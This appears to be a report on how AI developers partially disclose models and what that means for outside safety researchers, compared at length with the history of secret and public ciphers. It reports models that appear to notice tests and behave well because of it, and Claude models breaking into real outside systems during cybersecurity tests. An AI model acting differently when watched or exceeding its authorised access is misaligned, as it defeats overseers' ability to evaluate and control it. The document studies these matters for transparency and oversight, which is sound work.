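# Partial disclosure of AI systems and its effects on outside safety research

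## What AI developers release and what outside researchers need from it

Partial disclosure of an AI system means publishing some things about it and withholding others. Almost every AI developer (a company or institute that trains AI models) does this. Some sell access to a model over the internet but keep the model itself on their own servers. Others offer the whole model for download but don't disclose the text they trained it on. Developers also show unpublished material to a few chosen evaluators under contract. These choices affect what outsiders can learn about a model's safety and what competitors can copy.

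### From training data to a running service

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The model's computations depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they vary with that input.

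Building a model takes several stages, and each produces something the developer could publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists six: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building a system around the model, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers published almost everything. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process.

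Developers first gather training text, largely from the internet, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. They can then publish the text, a description of its sources and filters, or nothing. The Olmo team released both the mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens it used for training and the pool of 9 trillion it chose them from.

In pre-training, the model works through this text in batches. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in the run, and log the run's progress. Ettinger and colleagues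 released their intermediate checkpoints, logs and training code, so outsiders can find out when in training a behaviour first appeared.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The Olmo recipe does this in three steps. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally attempts problems, such as mathematics exercises, and is rewarded when its answer passes a check. Much of what matters for safety happens at this stage, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Many recent models also learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. A developer can show users the raw reasoning, a summary, or neither.

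Developers usually surround the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, so an outsider who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. Some models never leave the company. Others are available through an app or an API, an interface through which users send text to the developer's servers and get the model's output back. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. A model has open weights when anyone can download it, as with Meta's Llama 4. Developers of open-weight models usually still keep the data and training code private, but the most open releases, such as Olmo 3, include them. In the last stage, monitoring, the developer records how people use the model and what goes wrong, and can share these records or keep them private.

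*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found them most secretive about training data, computing power, usage and social impact. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the addition of new companies, but some of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers that release their models' weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

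### Four kinds of access

What a researcher can do with this material depends on the kind of access they have. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They took the names of the first three from security and software testing and coined the fourth themselves.

A researcher with black-box access can only choose inputs and see outputs. That is enough to test whether a chatbot that refuses to help with a poison in English also refuses in Zulu. The evidence comes from the real product, which is partly why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. But finding no failure in ten thousand attempts shows little about the inputs nobody tried, and Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Later experiments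 have tested this claim.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most often next-token probabilities, which let researchers measure how close a model came to answering a request it refused. If the model would open with "Sure" once in a million tries, a researcher who sees only outputs needs around a million tries to notice, but a single try is enough with access to the probabilities, provided the API reports numbers that small.

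Raw reasoning arguably belongs here as well, though it became common only after Casper and colleagues wrote. A model may notice that it is being tested and behave well because of it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, describes reading the reasoning as a primary method of checking whether a model has noticed. It lists several models that speculated in their reasoning about being in a test, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. This method would miss a model that suspects a test but leaves the suspicion out of its reasoning.

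White-box access means being able to read and change a model's weights and activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor might worry that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't seem to do this. With activations, the auditor can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot act on it, though the probe may simply be a bad one. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. An auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous skill that earlier training had suppressed comes back. Auditors can do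 all this without a copy of the weights, under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, in which researchers run their analyses on the developer's servers.

Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. It lets researchers investigate where a flaw came from. Casper and colleagues recount that researchers who searched some widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Researchers with only the weights of a model trained on such data would have had no list of sources to check.

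The first three of the four can be ordered from least to most, but the fourth does not fit that order. Someone who has downloaded all of a model's weights may know nothing about its data, and a reader of the training logs may have no model to run. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Position Paper* that the idea of a single "spectrum of access" can mislead in roughly this way. They separate which part of a model a developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is.

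### Outside researchers and the access gap

Here, an outside researcher is anyone who studies a model's safety and does not work for its developer. Some are academics. Others work at nonprofits such as METR (which evaluates AI models' capabilities and the resulting risks), at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at firms that a developer has hired to test a model. Much of their value comes from having less of a stake in the results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to the poor record, in other industries, of companies "checking their own homework". They also grant that many details relevant to safety are rightly confidential, so they want independent auditors to see those details under secure terms and report their conclusions publicly.

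Some outside researchers are more independent than others, though. An academic who downloads open weights has very few obligations to the developer. An evaluator who sees unreleased material usually does so under a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. For example, readers commenting on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay, asked whether METR could use Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, without its restrictions on AI research, and whether METR would be free to complain if it could not. A commenter from METR replied that this would depend on the agreement with the developer, and added that METR always states in its reports which version of a model it tested.

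The essay argues that outsiders are likely to fall further behind. Its author expects publicly available models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and lists five ways outsiders could end up with less than a developer's own staff. The developer may never release its best model, release it late, or add safeguards that do not apply to employees. It may also charge too much for heavy use, or deny outsiders the fine-tuning that would adapt the model to their work.

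Even a constant delay could put outside researchers at a growing disadvantage. If U(t) is the factor by which the best internal model at time t speeds up research, and δ is the delay before outsiders get that model, their disadvantage is the ratio U(t)/U(t−δ). If U grew exponentially at a fixed rate g, this ratio would stay at e^(gδ). The author expects the growth rate to rise, which would raise the ratio even with δ unchanged. With figures from a forecasting model and a three-month delay, insiders have a speed-up of 2.8 against 2 for outsiders in June 2028, 84 against 9 in February 2029, and 1,700 against 84 three months later. The ratio rises from 1.4 to about 9 and then to about 20. The author thinks these numbers overstate the gap, since much of outsiders' work will speed up less than software research. The dates depend on the forecast, but the ratio would rise whatever the dates, as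 long as growth keeps accelerating.

The points above concern using AI to do research. One commenter distinguished this from studying a model, for which fine-tuning, access to internals, and prefill (an API feature that lets the researcher write the start of the model's answer) matter more. Delayed access still harms such study, because outsiders examine an older model than the one the company is already using internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies such internal systems as an area where public knowledge is especially limited.

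It is hard to say whether the gap will widen. Developers earn money by selling access to good models, and the essay's author gave only about a 10% chance that the models then arriving would be the last generation widely on sale. By August, Fable 5 had a public list price, which Mozilla used in a comparison with open models. But safeguards have caused more trouble than the author expected. One commenter called the cybersecurity restrictions a huge issue for safety experiments, and another said that Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the filters on AI research. The gap could also narrow, because companies may come to trust their own employees less and build secure interfaces for them, which would be fairly easy to extend to outsiders.

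News coverage in autumn 2026 was mixed on whether outside evaluators were gaining access to AI companies' models and systems. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. A month later, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive had promised outsiders the same level of access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described a pilot programme that looked much more restrictive.

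### Two questions about any disclosure

A developer can release too much or too little. Kembery and colleagues point out that a public model can spread worldwide with no way to retract it, and that too little access can delay safety research during the years when models may still be fairly harmless to study. Anyone weighing a particular disclosure can start by asking which safety questions it newly makes answerable and how much money or time it saves a competitor.

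"Newly" matters because a table of test scores that anyone could reproduce through the API adds little, even if the scores are interesting. The second question should likewise count only what a competitor saves over its next-best option. Competitors can already read published papers, hire away staff, or train their own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), which can work even when the stronger model is available only through an API.

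Olmo 3 gives a feel for the sums. Training its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $2.75 million. That figure mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already settled on, and Ettinger and colleagues say that substantial new research ideas could have stretched the timeline a good deal. So a competitor who gets only the recipe saves much of the research and still pays for the run. One who downloads the weights saves both, at least until it wants to build the next model. For a leading commercial system the stakes are larger, with development from scratch costing hundreds of millions of dollars by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. (Neither question covers a further worry, that criminals may exploit what a developer publishes. It weighs most on open weights, since users can strip out their safeguards.)

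A disclosure can help outside researchers a lot while helping competitors very little. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larch, has a model that refuses 450 of the 500 dangerous requests in a public safety test, or 90%. Larch then publishes a list of the 200 test items that had slipped into its training data. The model refused all 200 of these, but only 250 of the remaining 300, about 83%. On requests absent from its training data, it therefore fails one time in six, rather than the one in ten that the headline score suggested. Outside researchers could not work this out without the list. Competitors gain almost nothing from it, because the test was already public and the list can't help anyone train a better model. If Larch had published its pre-training settings instead, a competitor might have skipped weeks of trial runs, and outside researchers would still have only the 90% figure.

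## What cryptographers learned from partly secret ciphers

Cryptographers were arguing about partial disclosure long before language models existed. A cipher is a procedure that turns readable text into unreadable text using a key, a secret number that sender and receiver share. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle.

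Every machine that uses a cipher contains its design, and sooner or later an enemy gets hold of a machine. Users can replace a leaked key in moments, but if the design leaks and the security depended on it, somebody has to invent a new cipher and replace all the machines.

Designers can follow the principle without publishing their ciphers. A government, for example, can design a cipher that would remain secure if published and then classify it. The case for publishing also depends on the claim that outsiders find flaws the designers missed or planted, and find them early enough to matter. That claim can be checked against the past fifty years, during which governments and companies have disclosed their ciphers to very different degrees.

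### DES: a public algorithm with secret reasons

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, traces DES to a bank that asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, copy a message authorising a payout and resend it repeatedly. The US National Bureau of Standards adopted IBM's cipher as a national standard in 1977 and published the full algorithm. IBM kept the design criteria (its reasons for building the cipher that way) secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which had also advised on the design.

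Critics needed only the published specification and some arithmetic to argue that the DES key was too short. The key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56, or about 7.2 × 10^16, possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. They campaigned unsuccessfully for a longer key. NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said in 1979 that the charge of tampering with the standard to weaken it was "totally false". But Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) cites declassified documents showing that NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, confirmed that the key was too short by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

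The other suspicion was much harder to settle. DES contains eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which takes in six bits and gives out four. They are the only part of the cipher that is not linear, and without them an attacker could recover the key with simple algebra. Anyone could read the tables, but outsiders did not know why they held those numbers. Because NSA had been involved, many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read encrypted traffic. In 1976, Hellman and six colleagues worked backwards from the tables and recovered several of the design criteria, but they could not tell whether those criteria were meant to strengthen the cipher or weaken it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also investigated, but its study was classified. The public got only an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption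 Standard*, and had to trust the committee instead of NSA.

What eventually settled the matter was an attack. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, started work in 1988 on a method they called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker who follows a single message through DES soon loses track of it, because the cipher mixes unknown key bits into the input of every S-box. Biham and Shamir followed pairs of messages instead. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the two messages have bits a and b at some point and the key bit there is k, then

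(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are much more likely than others. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences. In one of the DES S-boxes, the input difference 110100 produces only eight of the 16, and one of those, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who predicts 0010 is right one time in four. DES repeats its basic step for 16 rounds, and the attacker chains these predictions from round to round to predict the difference between the final outputs. A pair of messages that fits the prediction reveals part of the key.

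DES resisted this attack well, and Coppersmith, who had been on the design team, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes against it. One criterion was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. Others forced any predicted pattern through many S-boxes, so that many uncertain predictions all had to hold. The best remaining pattern involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and the predictions for all three hold with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir needed the pattern to hold for twelve rounds, six of them with active S-boxes, and 234^6 is about 1.6 × 10^14. That agrees with their own estimate of how many messages the attack takes. The attack is impractical because the attacker must choose all of those messages and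 get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt them.

So the secret design criteria had made the cipher stronger, although people had suspected them of hiding a weakness. IBM and NSA kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead over other countries in cryptography. Coppersmith was defending his own work, which is a reason for caution about his account. But anyone can check the published tables against his criteria, and the difficulty of Biham and Shamir's attack is independent evidence that the criteria protected the cipher.

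Outsiders took about sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis and twenty to learn the reasons for IBM's design. The delay harmed others. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and cryptographers outside the company broke versions of it by comparing pairs of messages, much as IBM could have done a decade earlier. IBM's secret criteria also had a gap. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than differential cryptanalysis. IBM had required that no single output bit of an S-box come close to a linear function of the inputs. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have been more useful, and he doesn't recall the team having one. An outsider might have spotted the omission if IBM had published its criteria in 1977.

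### Skipjack: a secret algorithm and an invited panel

In April 1993 the White House announced a plan to put strong encryption into telephones while letting the police, with legal authority, recover the keys. The encryption device, the Clipper chip, used an NSA cipher called Skipjack. The public learned that its key was 80 bits long, and little else. NSA classified the design because anyone who had it could build a compatible phone without the police access, and because it contained techniques that also protected military secrets.

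The government responded to suspicion about the cipher by inviting eleven outside experts to examine its design. They had to obtain security clearances and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the other five published their conclusions five weeks after their first meeting, in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

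Skipjack's designer took the panel through the complete algorithm and the rationale for each feature, and NSA staff helped the panel program its tests. The reviewers checked on an NSA supercomputer that the output looked random, tried the all-zero and all-one keys, and looked for structural weaknesses to differential cryptanalysis. But Brickell and colleagues wrote that a full evaluation would take "many man-years of effort", which they did not have, so they mainly reviewed NSA's process for designing and testing the cipher. The panel was therefore largely vouching for NSA's own design and testing. One member, Walter Tuchman, already knew the agency's work from the IBM team that designed DES with NSA's advice.

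The panel concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and that computer prices would have to fall for 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as it then did for DES. Skipjack was still classified, but the panel also found that its strength did not depend on its secrecy, which is the standard Kerckhoffs set for ciphers.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, which let outsiders check its security. Within a year, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had an attack on a version cut from 32 rounds to 31. It relied on a difference between two inputs that can never lead to a certain difference between their outputs over the middle rounds. The attacker guesses the key bits used in the outer rounds, works inwards from real pairs of messages, and discards every guess that implies the impossible result. With enough pairs, only the right key remains. The attack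 was faster than trying every key but still far from practical, and it did not extend to the full cipher.

The panel's verdict therefore held, but the public could not have learned from the report how small the cipher's safety margin was. An engineer who knows that a cipher has one round to spare will plan to replace it sooner than one who has read that there is "no significant risk". In the panel's defense, hardly anyone had used impossible differences to attack ciphers in 1993. But if the cipher had been public, attackers would have had those five years to think of the technique.

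Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the rest of the Clipper system much earlier, in 1994. Brickell and colleagues had left the system around the chip for a later report. Blaze tested a device that used the same scheme and found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data field meant for the police. By trying random values, about 65,000 on average, a user could produce a field that the receiving device accepted but the police could not use. Blaze had what AI auditors call black-box access, and he did not need to see Skipjack because the flaw lay in how the system responded to inputs.

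### A5/1 and TEA1: secret ciphers in millions of devices

Some designers published neither their cipher nor a review of it. GSM, the European mobile phone standard, encrypted calls with A5/1, a cipher designed in the late 1980s and given to manufacturers in confidence. An outline leaked in 1994. In 1999 Marc Briceno recovered the whole algorithm from an ordinary handset, and a year later Biryukov, Shamir and David Wagner showed that a single PC, after a large one-off computation, could find the key in minutes from about two seconds of a call's encryption stream. A5/2, a weaker version for export, was broken within weeks of its design becoming public. By the time these attacks were published, about 130 million people were using A5/1.

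The secret ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard for police forces, emergency services, ports and power grids, also became public, but more slowly. They date from the 1990s. The European standards body ETSI gave the specifications only to approved manufacturers, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements and protect their radios against reverse engineering. The ciphers stayed secret for more than two decades, until Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) published three of them in *All cops are broadcasting*.

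Meijer and colleagues bought a Motorola radio and used a bug in its command interface to run their own code on its main processor. From there they took over the signal processor, whose memory the manufacturer had left unprotected. The ciphers were in an encrypted module that the chip decrypted in a sealed area. The researchers could not read that area, but they could clear chosen parts of the chip's fast memory and measure how much longer each decryption took. The delays depended on the decryption key, which let the researchers recover the key piece by piece.

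Meijer and colleagues found that TEA1, the version approved for general use, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves only about 4.3 billion possible keys, and an ordinary laptop can find the right one in a minute, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment. At the same speed, finding a true 80-bit key would take around 500 million years. Meijer and colleagues call the weakening obviously deliberate. In July, ETSI (2023) denied that it was a backdoor, saying that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. ETSI also pointed out that the researchers had found no weakness in two of the other ciphers, TEA2 and TEA3.

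The owners of a port or a power grid had no way to know that their 80-bit key was really a 32-bit key. A foreign intelligence service could well have known, because it could steal the specification or take a radio apart without worrying about the licence terms. Meijer and colleagues make the general point that non-disclosure agreements stop academics, who obey them and want to publish, much more effectively than they stop spies.

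Secrecy seems to have discouraged researchers from studying the public parts of TETRA as well. Radios on the network set their clocks by signals that carry no proof of who sent them, and the clock determines the stream of bits that encrypts each message. An attacker who poses as a base station can turn a radio's clock back, make it reuse a stream, and so recover an earlier message. This flaw affects the strong ciphers too. Meijer and colleagues observe that anyone could have found it from the published standard, and speculate that the closed parts had put people off looking.

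In November 2023 ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish the algorithms and said it was open to independent academic reviews. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, the first installment of one such review, followed with a study of TEA3. It mentions that TEA7, the newer counterpart of TEA1, also reduces its key, in its case to 56 bits. Diffie and Hellman called that length too short in the 1970s. Export ciphers are still weakened despite publication, but buyers can now see how weak theirs are.

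### AES and SIKE: open competitions

When DES needed a successor, the US standards agency, by then called NIST, ran a public contest. Designers from around the world submitted fifteen candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1998, with full specifications and their reasons for each design choice. Rival teams then tried to break one another's ciphers. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose the Belgian cipher Rijndael in 2000. Governments now use it to protect their own networks, and ETSI cited it as the model when abandoning secrecy.

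Starting in 2016, NIST used the same method to find encryption that would withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, relied on the difficulty of finding a secret path between two elliptic curves. It had unusually short keys, and in early July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of the contest. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem to exploit extra information about the path, which SIKE published so that both parties could complete the exchange. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken another candidate, the signature scheme Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop.

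These breaks came before NIST had standardized either scheme, so no deployed equipment, such as police radios, had to be replaced. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but only alongside conventional encryption, which still protected the data.

Openness did not make the discovery quick, however. Researchers had proposed the method behind SIKE in 2011, so the fatal flaw was in public view for eleven years. If NIST's timetable had been a little shorter, it might have standardised a broken scheme. The contests added attention to publication: they offered a prize worth winning, gave rivals a reason to attack, and set a date before which nobody was supposed to rely on the result. The TETRA clock flaw shows that a weakness in a public document can go unnoticed when nobody has much reason to study it.

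### Attempts to control what outsiders publish

NSA's monopoly also depended on outsiders not making the same discoveries, but by the late 1970s they were making them. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the engineering society IEEE that cryptography papers at a coming symposium might violate arms export law. NSA denied having sent him, and a Senate committee agreed that he had acted on his own. According to Stanford Magazine, Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

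The secrecy orders of 1978 had the force of law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the case of George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. Six months after he applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office forbade him to disclose its principles to anyone but federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar in the press, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October.

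That same year, a Justice Department memorandum found it unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas. Inman sought a new law to restrict cryptographic research, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history.

With only persuasion left, Inman asked the American Council on Education to convene a study group, which in 1981 proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send a manuscript to NSA and to a journal at the same time. NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the study group, wrote the only dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from directly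 usable knowledge, and feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

Accounts disagree about what became of the system. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through it by 1982. NSA had objected to two of them, and both cases were settled amicably. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the system a failure and quoted a verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reported that it was still in effect, that NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that it seemed to have done no lasting harm to academic research. Inman recalled decades later that the process ran for about ten years and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

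Wallerstein's figures make it unlikely that everybody ignored the system, since the whole field was then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. They also suggest that NSA missed many papers. The procedure probably remained formally in place long after most new cryptographers had stopped using it. Wallerstein thought it worked as well as it did because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and because the reviewing agency used cryptography itself and could judge the papers. He warned that few other sciences shared those features. AI research today has many more researchers and no single reviewer that knows the subject as well as NSA knew cryptography.

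Even NSA could not always tell what was important. It reviewed and approved the grant application that funded Ron Rivest's work on RSA, the system that later secured much of the internet. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was so general that NSA "did not spot the threat". NSA had feared that foreign governments would adopt the new methods, but Inman told Stanford Magazine that they did so much later than he had expected, and that if he could decide again he would want strong encryption to reach the public faster.

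### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI researchers adopted the vocabulary of this history early on. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable fake news, and described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics of the decision drew on the same tradition when they argued that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed something to study, and that obscurity was no protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the whole debate had borrowed conclusions that hold for software bugs but may not hold for AI.

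Their argument starts from the fact that a publication can help both the people who want to misuse a technology and the people trying to stop them. Attackers gain only if they could not have found the knowledge themselves and are able to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those competent enough to apply a result but not to discover it. For defenders to gain, somebody must also work on a fix, a fix must exist, and it must reach everyone at risk without too much expense or effort.

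Software bugs usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Locks don't meet them, because locksmiths can't send out a patch. In 2003 Blaze, who had tested the Clipper scheme, showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key that fits one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Plans for a uranium centrifuge fit the conditions even less well, since they help a country build a bomb but don't help its neighbours protect themselves.

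Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is more like exploiting a flaw in a lock than a flaw in software. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls and put up with its false alarms. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

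Critics of OpenAI's decision had already replied that determined attackers would reproduce the work regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that all attackers count, including the many who could not have reproduced it alone. The TETRA case suggests a better version of the critics' reply, because secrecy kept TEA1 from the people relying on it but not from the attackers of most concern. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own criteria, publishing TEA1 would have told capable attackers little and defenders a great deal. This argument is persuasive for anything that ships inside a product, because a patient owner can extract it. It is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where an attacker has to break in first.

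Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is about deliberate misuse, and only an appendix discusses technology that is itself defective. Much of what safety researchers want to know concerns defects, such as whether a model misleads its users or behaves differently when tested. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it once for every user, which in their framework is about the best position a defender can be in. So a good argument against publishing instructions for building a powerful model need not count against publishing a list of its known failures. This assumes that the developer knows how to correct the failures. Until it does, attackers can also use the list to decide what to try. Security researchers handle this problem by warning the manufacturer first. Meijer and colleagues began doing so more than a year before they published.

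Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI less well. It requires only a cipher's key to stay secret, and a key is short and easy to replace. A model's weights are both the design and the asset to be protected, so the developer cannot publish them and keep them safe by withholding something small. Replacing a broken cipher protects future messages, although an eavesdropper who recorded TEA1 traffic years ago can read it today. But releasing a new model does nothing about copies of the old one, which nobody can recall.

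Commercial interests differ too. A bank gains when other banks adopt its cipher, because it can then exchange messages with them, whereas an AI company loses much of what it has to sell when rivals adopt its weights.

Cryptographers also agree that any method faster than trying every key counts as breaking a cipher. Castryck and Decru could prove that their attack worked with a program that anyone could run in an hour or so. Every large language model gives some bad answers, so an outsider who finds another has not shown whether the model is dangerous. Opening a model to thousands of testers would produce many more findings but might not settle that question.

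The principle applies best to the safeguards around a model. A filter that works only while nobody knows its rules is much like TEA1. But all filters make mistakes, and an attacker who can study one closely will find them faster, so most developers would weaken their filters somewhat by publishing them today. They can still give testers every detail, as NSA did with Skipjack.

Of these secrets, the DES design criteria most resemble what AI developers withhold about training. Publishing them would have answered a safety question, whether the cipher had a trapdoor, but it would also have given rivals a technique they could use elsewhere. The Skipjack panel tried to answer that kind of question without revealing the technique, and AI companies now invite outside evaluators for similar reasons. The panel had five weeks and spent much of that time reviewing the NSA's account of its own tests.

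## Papers, system cards and risk reports

Most people who study a commercial AI model have only what its developer chose to write about it, whereas the Skipjack panel could examine the cipher itself. Developers usually publish this information in one of three kinds of document. A method paper describes a way of training or testing models. A system card accompanies a particular model and covers the developer's tests, the risks they revealed and the safeguards. In a risk report, a developer argues that its current models together pose no more than a stated level of danger.

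Method papers are the easiest to check because another team can try the method on its own model. That team's results won't show whether the developer used the method on the model it sells, or changed it first. Readers of a system card can look for missing tests. If the card includes tests of dangerous requests only in English, they can try other languages through the API, but they can't tell whether the developer also did so and left out the result. A risk report is an argument, so a careful reader with no access to the model can find a step that doesn't follow, but can't tell from the text whether the premises are true.

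Developers can also be wrong about their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Readers of the July announcement could not have known that its count was wrong. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

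### How technical detail narrowed

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the model's size (175 billion weights in 96 layers), the five sources of its training text with the share of each, and the amount of computation. Readers could check that these figures fitted together. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens need about

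6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

operations. OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10^23. It also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would cost too much, and it estimated how far the overlap had affected the scores.

Outside researchers and competitors both used this openness. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested GPT-3 and similar models at several sizes and found that the largest were generally the least truthful. They could not have shown this without knowing the models' sizes. A year later, Meta built a model as big as GPT-3, largely following the published design.

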